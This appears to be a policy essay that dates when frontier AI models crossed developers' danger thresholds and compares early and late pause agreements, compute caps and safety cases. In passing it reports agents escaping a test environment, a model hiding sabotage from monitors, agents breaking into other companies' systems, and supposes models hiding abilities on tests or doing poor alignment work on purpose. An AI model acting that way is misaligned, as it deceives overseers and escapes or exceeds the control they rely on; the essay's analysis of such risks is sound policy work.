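GPT-4 scored 126 on the index at its release in March 2023. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. At that pace, one point takes about 26 days. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are roughly eight points apart, which is also the average lead of the best closed models over the best open-weight ones in 2026. Epoch AI puts that lead at four months.

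### Which models came first?

In biology, the first trigger came with Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. OpenAI warned in June that its coming models might reach a High rating in biology, and it gave ChatGPT Agent that rating in July (Axios, *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*, 2025).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), dated 5 February, says that model was the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. Some sources name GPT-5.4 instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published a month later, calls GPT-5.4 the first *general-purpose* model with the safeguards for High. The two cards are consistent because GPT-5.3-Codex is a specialised programming model.

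GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cyber attack. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first that OpenAI rated High in AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). This seems to be the first time a leading developer has declared that a model passed one of the developer's own thresholds for automated research.

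The table dates each threshold by the release of the model:

| Threshold | First model | Date | Developer's judgement | ECI | Gap since the previous crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Not ruled out | 143.0 | |
| High in cyber attack | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | Not ruled out | 156.2 | 8.5 months, 13 points |
| Critical in cyber attack | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Reached | About 165 | 7 months, about 9 points |
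| High in AI self-improvement | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | Rated High | About 168 | 2.5 months, about 3 points |
| New biological weapons | None; Claude Mythos 5 was a close call | June 2026 | Not reached | About 162 | Not crossed |

Epoch's index has no score for Mythos 5, so the last row uses Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in the same month. The scores for the two versions of Astra are also estimates, because Epoch's data end in August 2026. They are the values that Epoch's trend line predicts for a new leading model on each release date. The 90% ranges are wide, at 162 to 171 for September and 165 to 174 for November. The estimates may be slightly high, because none of the models that Epoch scored between mid-June and mid-August beat Fable 5. The three-point gap between the Astra versions is only the rise that the trend line predicts over the two and a half months between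 their releases.

The first row is also odd because Opus 4 triggered a biological threshold when o3, a stronger model overall, had not. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it judged the model to be below High in biology, cyber attack and self-improvement. Opus 4 came out five weeks later with a lower index, 143.0 against 147.1, and the error ranges don't overlap. Opus 4 may have been better at biology than its index suggests, but the two companies also used different tests and had to decide how much doubt to tolerate.

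The choice affects the size of the first gap. Measured from o3, the best model available in May 2025, the gap to High in cyber attack is 9 points instead of 13.

Developers' documents give no comparable dates for persuasion or autonomous replication. However, in Anthropic's simplified tests, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 copied a smaller model across several devices. GLM-5.2 has an index score of 152, which the best closed models passed in November 2025. If the ability to spread copies rises with general ability, those models could probably have done the same months before anyone published the result.

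### What a hold at each point would have left people with

The table gives examples of what the leading models could do around each date:

| Hold begins at | Software | Science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological weapons, May 2025 | Hacking was still weak: GPT-5, three months later, solved 27% of OpenAI's challenges | o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities; experimental models solved school olympiad problems that July |
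| High in cyber attack, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex found and exploited flaws in web applications in about 90% of attempts, without seeing the code | It beat the median virologist at troubleshooting, but not the median expert at correcting laboratory protocols |
| Close call on new biological weapons, June 2026 | Models seemed to be finding software flaws at scale | Claude Mythos Preview could find the attack on HAWK, a proposed signature standard |
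| Critical in cyber attack, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of a set of real research bugs and completed 73% of a set of computer tasks | It scored 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems and could largely reproduce biological AI models from published papers |
| High in AI self-improvement, November 2026 | OpenAI's agents had completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours the month before | AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month |

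OpenAI collected 41 research bugs from its own experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. Some required the model to discover, without being told what to look for, that another model was misbehaving. A company that stopped in early 2026 would have given up an assistant that can do most of this work.

Astra was also much faster than GPT-5.6 Sol at ordinary office tasks. In OpenAI's simulations, it took about 40 minutes per task on a computer-use test, compared with about 75 for Sol, and succeeded more often. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, adds that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

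AI's ability in mathematics changed most over the period. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. A hold in May would have begun before that. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a proof that came through Claude and was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

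Models still had obvious weaknesses in mid-2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports signs that AI was finding software flaws at scale, but also describes a complex board game at which models struggled to improve with experience. People who want an assistant that learns a job over several months would have reason to regret a hold then.

An agreement would also have to say whether people may use the model that triggers the hold. If the hold is set at the Critical level for cyber attack, this decides whether people are left with Astra or with Sol. Nearly four weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI could not rule out that it had the dangerous ability, so a strict rule would have kept the model inside the company. On a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99% of the problems in four tries and Sol solved 69%. Both attackers and defenders who study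 malicious software would notice the difference.

### Do all the abilities rise together?

Epoch's curves work reasonably well across many kinds of test, which suggests that models good at one thing are usually good at others. A single index would be of little use without this correlation. But the index is an average, so a dangerous ability can move well ahead of it or fall behind.

OpenAI's score on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Axios. Epoch has no score for that Codex model, but GPT-5.1, released the same month, scored 149.6 on Epoch's general capability index, practically the same as GPT-5's 150.0. Since the general models had not improved, the jump probably happened because OpenAI had made the Codex model especially good at long programming tasks, not because a small general gain produced a large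 one on this test.

The step from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra was uneven too:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 targets | 10 of 22 targets |
| Working out what a program does, with four tries | 69% | 99% |
| Reproducing biological AI models from papers, compared with the published performance | 69% | 83% |
| Predicting how mutations change a human protein (1 is perfect) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
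| Predicting which variants of a gene-therapy virus shell will package correctly (1 is perfect) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Answering questions on human pathogens | 66.5% | 65.9% |

Astra's clearest improvement in biology was on a task that is largely programming: it got much better at rebuilding other people's biological software. It hardly improved at predicting what a virus shell will do, and it stayed below the provisional danger threshold of 0.60 that OpenAI set for both prediction tests. This is why the same model could be Critical in cyber attack without being Critical in biology.

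Persuasion seems to follow general ability even less closely. In the British experiments, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which scores 138 on Epoch's index. Epoch doesn't list that version of GPT-4o, but the November 2024 version scored only 129. OpenAI's later fine-tuning had made GPT-4o more persuasive, which a general index might not reflect.

Two models released on the same day can also get different ratings for research automation. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol below High, although it rated both Critical in cyber attack and High in biology.

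A trigger based on one ability therefore can't guarantee the level of the others. If hacking had improved more slowly and research more quickly, developers could have reached High in self-improvement before Critical in cyber attack. The order in the table reflects the models that companies chose to build, and a different emphasis in training could change the order of the next thresholds.

### How far can the dates be trusted?

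**The thresholds differ in severity.** The High threshold for self-improvement is a warning level, far below the complete automation of research, while Critical is OpenAI's top level for hacking. The High threshold comes after the Critical one in the table, but that doesn't mean it marks a greater danger.

**Two of the four crossings are precautions.** OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was High in cyber attack. The model had passed all three of the company's hacking tests, but OpenAI calls these necessary but not sufficient, partly because the practice networks had no defenders to interrupt an attack. It did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex on the professional hacking challenges and scored only slightly higher on the web flaws, 90% compared with 87%. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because that model was not consistent enough. A slightly different pass mark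 could have moved this crossing by weeks in either direction.

**Counting refusals as correct answers can make a model seem to cross a danger threshold before it does.** Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly on one test of laboratory knowledge, but OpenAI also counted its many refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%, above the pass mark of 80%. This is a sensible precaution, since a model that refuses may have knowledge that a jailbreak could bring out. But a developer can then raise a model's danger score by training it to refuse more.

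More than a year after the first biological crossing, OpenAI was still treating its best model, Astra, as High in biology only as a precaution. Astra passed three of the four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. On the fourth, which asks models to correct laboratory protocols, Astra scored 45% even with refusals counted as correct, below the pass mark of 54%. OpenAI says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. So May 2025 is when a company first acted on the danger, but the ability itself may have arrived later.

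**Release dates can also be too late.** For a danger that begins in training, the relevant date is when the model first had the ability. Developers rarely publish that date, though OpenAI's doubts about Astra on 7 August are an exception.

**Companies change the thresholds.** Anthropic dropped its threshold for automating entry-level research in February 2026, two weeks after announcing that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet it but that ruling it out was getting harder. If Anthropic had kept the threshold and applied a "cannot rule it out" rule, research automation might have entered the table in the spring instead of November, before Critical in cyber attack.

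These problems affect the exact dates and, for research automation, possibly the order. They hardly affect the conclusion that AI has already crossed the thresholds. For Critical in cyber attack, for example, that conclusion would be false only if OpenAI were wrong that a model broke into a current browser by itself.

### Most of the proposed stopping points have passed

If the leading developers now chose any of the four crossed thresholds as their trigger, the hold would begin on the day they signed. Their choice among the four would affect only the reason given for stopping, and people would keep today's models, at an index of about 168, in every case.

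The alternative is to withdraw models until the most capable one left is below the line. For known biological weapons, that would mean going back about 20 points or more, to the models of early 2025. Customers would lose most of the abilities in the table. Unless the developers agreed to delete the newer models' weights, they would still have them, and thieves could still steal them.

Open-weight models make such a retreat even less useful. GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, scores 5 points more than o3 and 9 more than Opus 4. If open-weight models are still about four months behind, the best of them now roughly match the closed models of August, which were more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex. Going back to the models released before any was rated High in cyber attack would leave paying customers of OpenAI and Anthropic with weaker models than anyone can get for free.

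The thresholds still ahead include the one for new biological weapons, a two-month time horizon and the replacement of a company's research staff. It is disputed whether Anthropic's threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress, is also still ahead. Any of these could serve as the stopping point, but only if the agreement is ready before a model crosses it. At 14 points a year, AI would advance further during a 12-month negotiation than the roughly 12 points between High in cyber attack and High in self-improvement. If such a negotiation had begun in February 2026 with Critical in cyber attack as the trigger, it would still be under way now, three months after a model crossed that threshold.

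## Is it better to stop at an early trigger or a late one?

Models have already crossed several of the published thresholds, so developers who agreed on a hold today would either stop at once or pick a later stopping point. People who want a hold disagree about which is better. Some fear that nobody will manage to stop later. Others think a hold with today's models would waste time, because better models could do most of the alignment research.

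### The case for stopping early

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would halt progress towards superintelligence until people know how to make it safe, potentially for decades. The institute presents this as sensible even for people who put the chance of human extinction at only 10%.

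One reason to stop early is that people may miss the moment when models become dangerous. Samuel Hammond, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, points out that the slow pace of human work used to give researchers time between models to find out what the latest one could do. Hammond expects that once AI does all the research, a jump as large as the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 will happen at least every 24 hours, and no existing test of a dangerous ability works that fast.

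Stopping may also get harder with each generation of AI. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* warns that developers close to human-level AI will be under heavy pressure to believe whatever lets them continue. By then AI may also have changed the economy so much that plans made today no longer work. But the essay adds that if AI takes people's jobs, the public may dislike it enough to force a stop that is politically impossible now.

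The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the danger is already great enough that it isn't rational for anyone at a frontier company to work on making models more capable. He argues that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz didn't agree in August, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, gives an example of why rivals might follow. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, the country has a reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, which is probably worse than anything the country could gain by winning. So both countries can be better off keeping to an agreement, as long as both believe in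 the danger. Accidents with more capable models might persuade more governments of the danger, which could make a later agreement easier.

Stopping early could also reduce support for a later stop. Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts that a pause today might make another one more likely, but says it could make one less likely if people see nothing useful come of it. He thinks almost nothing useful would have come from pausing shortly after GPT-4.

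### The case for stopping late

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much later stop, which it calls Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They agree in 2029 to avoid a race, let AI reach the level of top human experts by 2035, and then pause for five years. *A short summary of AI 2040* contrasts this with a complete and permanent pause, called Plan S. The group prefers Plan A because it wants research on aligning and controlling AI to keep advancing.

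*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises how Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, would use the time. Developers would first build AI systems that monitor one another, then expert-level AIs that are honest and cooperative, though not yet guaranteed to stay so in every situation. Vast numbers of these AIs, perhaps thinking much faster than people, would work on alignment until they had designed systems that people could understand better or even prove safe. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo thinks the problem is probably solvable, but not in three months, and he doesn't expect people to solve it in time.

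The reason to choose a late trigger is that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow. *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* (2025) recommends waiting to pause until AI makes AI researchers about ten times as productive, on the expectation that people will make less and less progress on alignment without that help.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a different reason to stop late. He considers only the interests of people alive now, many of whom will die of illness or old age if a safe superintelligence arrives too late to save them. Under many of his assumptions, the best strategy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026). Developers would move quickly to human-level AI, then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

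This conclusion depends heavily on whose interests count. Carlsmith considers ignoring future generations a glaring omission, since they would lose everything in an extinction and very little from a ten-year delay. He also thinks Bostrom's yearly death risk of 2.5% is too high, since about 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Häggström goes further in *Full speed ahead* and calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

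### Does alignment research need more capable models?

In 2023 opponents of a pause argued that it would leave alignment researchers testing their ideas on models no better than GPT-4. Researchers make progress by trying a method, seeing where it fails and correcting it, which requires models that fail in interesting ways. Before GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on, so they relied mostly on theory. The opponents thought that little of this theory had helped with modern models. They also argued that alignment and capability are hard to separate. Training on human feedback, for instance, made models both better behaved and more useful.

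Karnofsky replied that year, in *We're not ready*, that the models of the time already allowed researchers to learn a huge amount. Whoever was right then, the argument he was answering is much weaker now. Agents have escaped from a test environment, and Astra has hidden sabotage from its monitors when told to. Researchers have plenty of failures to study, and the models that produced them would stay available during a hold.

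The remaining part of the argument is the worry that results may not carry over to later models. A monitor that works on today's models may be useless on a later one that can think without writing anything down. Researchers could then spend years solving the problems of models that nobody plans to use again.

People also disagree about whether models will become dangerous before they can speed up research much. Those who doubt they will point out that models have improved faster at programming and mathematics than at covert sabotage, and that they haven't clearly behaved worse as they improved. Others reply that the harmlessness of current models is weak evidence that a model able to double the speed of alignment research would also be harmless.

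In 2026 the first serious warning signs and the first large speed-up arrived almost together. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July, and in October METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Neither settles the question, since the breach did little damage and METR measured progress in capabilities, while alignment may not be improving as quickly.

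### A simple model of the choice

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Its numbers are illustrative guesses. Suppose alignment needs *W* = 15 years of work by people without AI. If models make the work *m* times as fast, it takes *W*/*m* years. Suppose also that each year of the hold carries a risk *h* of catastrophe, for example because someone misuses an existing model or a model escapes. The total risk by the time the work is done is:

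total risk = 1 − e^(−*hW*/*m*)

| Stop | Speed-up (*m*) | Yearly risk (*h*) | Length of hold | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1.5 | 0.5% | 10 years | 4.9% |
| Middle | 3 | 2% | 5 years | 9.5% |
| Late | 10 | 5% | 1.5 years | 7.2% |

The early stop is the safest here even though it takes the longest. Since *W* is the same for every stop, the best one has the lowest *h*/*m*. Waiting for a better model makes sense only if the model speeds up the work by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk. Between the early and middle stops, the speed doubles but the yearly risk quadruples. To match the early stop, the late models would have to make the work 15 times as fast, not ten.

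Small changes in the guesses can change the ranking. If people had to check so much of the late models' work that it went only five times as fast, the hold would last three years and the risk would almost double, to 13.9%. If instead better safeguards halved the late models' yearly risk, the total risk would fall to 3.7%, and the late stop would be safest.

Under Amdahl's law, a speed-up of 1.5 corresponds to AI doing a third of the work instantly, a speed-up of 3 to two-thirds, and a speed-up of 10 to 90%. Anthropic's August figures suggest a speed-up somewhat above 1.35, so a hold that began now would fall around the early stop, or between the early and middle ones.

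The calculation also assumes that people finish all the work, which may be too cautious. Carlsmith suggests weighing the benefit of each further year of waiting against its harm. He puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove that risk, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the danger from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy for at least a few years. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) makes a similar comparison, and Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent.

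*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed calculation. Unlike the one above, it separates the danger of having a model in use from the danger of training a stronger one. It covers an 18-month progression from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top experts at almost everything. Following the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes a 75% risk of catastrophe without a pause. In Gan's calculation, a 12-month pause at the start cuts that risk to 15%.

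Waiting helps noticeably only if alignment research becomes three times as productive by the end of the climb and half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by then. If both are true, the best time to pause is after about nine months, but that lowers the risk only to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing at once. In the basic version, pausing in the last month or so of the climb makes things worse, because the existing model is already so dangerous. These results favour the earliest stop that Gan considers, which is at fully automated software engineering. They don't show that stopping earlier would be better.

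### What if the hold lasts only five years?

The early stop needs ten years for the alignment work, and few people expect rivals to keep an agreement for that long. If the agreement lasts only five years, researchers will have done half of the work under the early stop, but will finish just in time under the middle one.

The risk after the hold depends on how dangerous it is to continue with alignment work unfinished. Suppose that continuing with no alignment work has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that doing half the work cuts this to 10%. The early stop's total risk, including the five years of the hold, then rises from 4.9% to 12.2%. The middle and late stops stay at 9.5% and 7.2%, so the early stop goes from having the lowest risk of the three to having the highest.

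With a five-year hold, the early stop remains the safest only if the danger of continuing with no alignment work is below about 10%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were 5 to 10%, far below the AI Futures Project's 75%. These figures don't measure quite the same thing, but they show that reasonable people could put the danger above or below 10%.

On this argument, a greater danger makes the early stop look worse. That seems to conflict with the views of the people who fear AI most, who usually want to stop earliest, but they also tend to expect a much longer hold and to distrust AI's help. According to Carlsmith, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would use the time to make people intelligent enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade.

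Whether a hold could last that long depends partly on how quickly people outside it catch up. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At that rate, someone with a tenth of a leading developer's computing power could reach the level where the leaders stopped in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth could in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a hold, since fewer people would be working on AI and they would have fewer computers. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident in a hold for at least a few years, but he doubts that it could last for decades.

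*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries and gets a shorter time. As the countries' computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier, so inspectors have to detect it sooner. Eventually the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the countries. In Gan's example, this happens after 18.9 months, or after 25.5 months if both countries do verified safety research during the pause, and 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement doesn't work at all.

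In the simple model, an 18.9-month hold would allow time for about 16% of the work after an early stop and about 32% after a middle one. The work would be finished only after a late stop, with less than a month to spare. That close fit is a coincidence between two sets of assumptions, but fast alignment research does matter more when a hold is short.

Growing computing power would also make the end of the hold more dangerous. If it doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, developers would have about a thousand times as much after five years. If they could use it all at once, the next model might be far more capable than the last. The agreement would therefore have to limit new data centres or let developers use the extra computing power only gradually.

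### The danger of overshooting

With a late stop, developers may also overshoot the target because they misread a test, argue about the result or make a larger advance than they expected. Suppose they overshoot 10% of the time and half of those cases end in catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe before the hold begins is then 5%, which raises the late stop's total risk from 7.2% to 11.9%.

| Stop | Unlimited hold | Five-year hold | Five-year hold, with overshooting |
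|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4.9% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Middle | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Late | 7.2% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

A different stop comes out ahead in each version, though the yearly risks and speed-ups are the same in all of them. The middle stop's lead is also fragile, because developers could overshoot that trigger too. If overshooting it added more than about 2.6%, the late stop would be ahead again.

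A late hold can also fail after it has begun. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines what happens if a country breaks the agreement when everyone has AI at the level of human experts. If inspectors take several days to notice, the intelligence explosion may already be over. Even if other countries destroy the cheater's data centres, the cheater may have already copied the new model elsewhere. It could also use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the inspection system. Cheating on an early hold would be slower, so others would have more time to respond.

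These dangers are smaller if people don't rely on a single stop. Carlsmith proposes deciding again at each new level of capability whether it is safe to continue, much as company safety policies are supposed to require. Developers would then take smaller steps and could learn from each one. But each decision to continue needs an inspector whom both sides trust with their secrets, and finding one may be the hardest part for the United States and China.

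### How the five abilities affect the choice

The five abilities affect the yearly risk, the speed of alignment research and the length of a hold in different ways:

| Ability | Yearly risk | Speed of alignment research | Length of the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Raises it through misuse | Hardly any effect | Little effect |
| Cyber attack | Raises it through misuse and escape | Helps somewhat: models can find holes in containment | Shortens it if thieves take the models |
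| Persuasion | Raises it if models can sway their overseers | Hardly any effect | Could shorten it by weakening public support |
| Autonomous replication | Raises it because copies are hard to remove | Little effect | Shortens it if copies can improve themselves |
| Automation of AI research | Raises it: models can help build stronger ones in secret | Helps the most | Shortens it because cheating pays more |

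The ability to help with biological weapons adds risk and has almost no benefit for alignment, so in the simple model there is no reason to wait for it before stopping. Carlsmith says that rising biological risk is a reason to pause earlier, if at all, because the models already in use would make each year of the pause more dangerous. Persuasion and autonomous replication are similar. But developers cannot get the useful abilities without some of these dangerous ones, because the same general models provide both. Filters, access limits and better security can lower the yearly risk while leaving researchers with the models they need.

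Automating AI research raises the risk but also speeds up alignment work, because aligning a model takes many of the same skills as improving one. Both require choosing experiments, writing code and interpreting the results. Developers who stop before AI takes over the last few research tasks avoid much of the danger but give up much of the help with alignment.

However, AI may not speed up capability and alignment research equally. Checking whether a model has become more trustworthy is much harder than checking whether a training program runs faster, which a computer can do quickly. If AI made capability research ten times as fast and alignment research only three times as fast, waiting for more automation would do more harm than good. A model could also do poor alignment work on purpose, and people might mistake a large quantity of it for progress.

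### Which inputs are known?

Nobody knows *W*. The calculation uses 15 years, but the true figure could be five or fifty, and the work might need ideas that nobody has had yet. The yearly risks are guesses too, since no catastrophe of this kind has happened. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, although both of Gan's models depend on that number.

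There is more evidence about how long a hold could last, because researchers have measured growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms. But those trends come from years when developers were racing, and they can't show how well governments would enforce an agreement.

The speed-up is the easiest of these numbers to measure. Researchers have begun to measure how much AI helps with research in general, but there is much less evidence on alignment. Outside assessors could give some teams of alignment researchers the best models and other teams none, then set them all the same problems, such as finding a fault deliberately trained into a model. The assessors would already know the fault, so they could score teams on whether they found it, not on how confident their reports were or how much code they wrote. If the assessors repeated the trial with each new generation of models, developers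 would learn whether waiting for better models brings more help with alignment.

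## Should one capability decide, or several, or something other than capability?

An agreement on a hold could name one dangerous capability as the trigger or list several. If it lists several, the hold could begin when the first one appears, or only when a model has more than one. The agreement could also set a separate response for each capability and keep the full stop for the one or two that need it. Other proposals don't depend on particular dangerous capabilities. They would limit computing power, require a safety case, cap a general measure of intelligence or make developers wait between models.

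### Ways to combine triggers

Suppose the leading developers had agreed in early 2025 to watch for three thresholds: help with known biological weapons, cyber attacks at the Critical level, and AI that can replace a company's research staff. In May 2025, models reached the biological threshold or came too close to rule it out. They reached the cyber threshold in September 2026. No developer has declared that a model has reached the research threshold.

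| Rule | What would have happened | Best models people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first | A hold from May 2025 | About the level of Claude Opus 4 and o3 |
| Stop at any two | A hold from September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, if people may use the model that triggers the hold |
| Stop when all three are present | No hold yet | Today's models and their successors |
| Staged response | Filters and vetted access from May 2025, a short pause for better containment in September 2026, and a hold only once AI can replace research staff | Today's models and their successors |

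If developers stop at the first threshold they reach, later ones have no effect, so the cyber and research thresholds would have made no difference here. They would matter only if the abilities had arrived in another order, which is possible, because the order depends partly on what companies choose to build. Using several thresholds covers that possibility, but it could also halt development needlessly if any of them doesn't justify a full stop, and the one for known biological weapons doesn't.

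Waiting for all three abilities before starting the hold is worse. If AI had learned to replace research staff first, developers could have kept building through the fastest part of the acceleration until a model could also help an amateur make a virus. They could have avoided the hold altogether by leaving biology out of the training data. Negotiators acting in bad faith could also exploit this rule, because adding an ability to the list can only delay the hold.

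Requiring two abilities together makes sense when the harm depends on both. A model that hides its intentions is more dangerous if it is also an expert hacker, and OpenAI's framework already calls for extra safeguards for that combination.

Combining triggers also changes how often testing errors lead to the wrong decision. Suppose each of three tests raises a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real ability 20% of the time, and that the errors are independent. The chances of a stop are then:

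| Rule | No dangerous ability present | One present | All three present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first | 27% | 84% | 99% |
| Stop at any two | 3% | 15% | 90% |
| Stop at all three | 0.1% | 0.8% | 51% |

A rule that stops development only when tests find two dangerous capabilities usually won't take effect when a model has just one. It makes more sense to require positive results from two different tests of the *same* capability. Even then, the tests' errors may not be independent, since a model that hides its abilities could do so on every test.

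A staged rule avoids much of this by matching the response to the danger. Part of the response to biological risk can come from outside AI companies. For example, a California bill that OpenAI endorsed in September would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards. A false alarm about biology would then lead to some unnecessary screening instead of delaying AI progress by years.

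Under a staged rule, developers can treat every stage as one more set of safeguards and never reach the point where they have to stop. The agreement should therefore say what happens if a safeguard fails. For example, if outside testers can still get past a developer's containment after a fixed number of weeks, the developer should have to stop training more capable models until the testers can no longer do so.

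### How wide should the buffer be?

Developers need time to confirm a result and stop, so an agreement can set one level of ability at which they must report and a higher one at which they must stop. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends this for a scenario in which the US government takes control of building AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of thinking. Technical staff would report on a regular schedule, such as every quarter, whenever a model showed an ability on a list, and after each set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements such as better algorithms).

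In 2025 OpenAI tested its models at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, these intervals come to about 4, 8 and 10 months. If progress became twice as fast, the intervals would halve, while a quarterly report would cover twice as much progress.

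The necessary width of the buffer depends on the pace of progress:

buffer = progress per year × years needed to confirm the result and stop

OpenAI took 25 days to reach its conclusion about Astra. If the other developers needed another 90 days to check the evidence and wind down their training, the delay would be 115 days. The best models gain about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so the buffer would have to be about 4.4 points wide to cover that delay. It would have to be 8.8 points wide at twice that pace and 44 points at ten times the pace, which is slightly more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. A buffer can therefore protect a hold that begins before AI research speeds up greatly, but would do little for one that begins later.

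To find the lower level, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, has proposed watching for precursory capabilities, the smaller skills a model needs before it can have the dangerous one. For example, a model must be able to install a model on an unfamiliar computer before it can survive on its own. A skill is a useful precursor only if the model needs it. Passing a bank's identity checks is a poor precursor, because a model that can break into computers doesn't need a bank account to pay for rented ones.

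Somebody also has to act on the reports. Hastings-Woodhouse would send them to the project's leadership, its auditors and a separate risk team, and would let technical staff as well as leaders start an emergency pause. One model for urgent warnings is CRITIC, a US government system set up in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. In a hold among private companies, the warnings would also have to reach the other developers, who would otherwise not know that they too were close to the stopping point.

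### A cap on computing power

Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count without judging what a model can do. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore make computing power the main point of control in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They see no technological obstacle to setting compute thresholds, tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres, but say capability thresholds still need significant work. Some enforcement tools, such as chips that would reliably report their location or block forbidden uses, are much further off.

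The institute's researchers also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced factories make them, and rival countries could check that a factory was idle without seeing each other's models. As a last resort, a country could stop production on its own. But running existing models during a hold would also require chips, so a moratorium would limit how many people could use those models.

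The main weakness of a compute cap is that algorithms keep improving. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, a model trained at the cap in five years could match one trained today with 181 times as much computing power (2^7.5 ≈ 181). If it halves every 14 months, the factor is about 20. The cap would have to fall by the same factor to keep capability constant.

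Barnett and colleagues accept that a halt may also have to restrict research on algorithms. The possible measures they list include banning some lines of research, monitoring researchers' computers and tracking where key researchers work. They acknowledge that these would greatly expand international authority over AI development. Many people who would accept data centre inspections would object to these measures, and new algorithms are also much easier to hide than data centres.

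A cap on training would also not cover research done by existing models, so the agreement would have to limit the computing power developers spend on that research too.

### A required safety case

Under a capability trigger, developers can continue until somebody shows that a model is dangerous. If a safety case is required instead, they must stop unless they can show that continuing is safe enough. Because uncertainty then counts against further training, this requirement suits dangers that testers can't measure well, including any that nobody has thought of yet.

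Anthropic and OpenAI both support something like this for the whole industry. OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how companies run training, and investigations when a model misbehaves. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and doubts that developers can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because models become more complex in unexpected ways.

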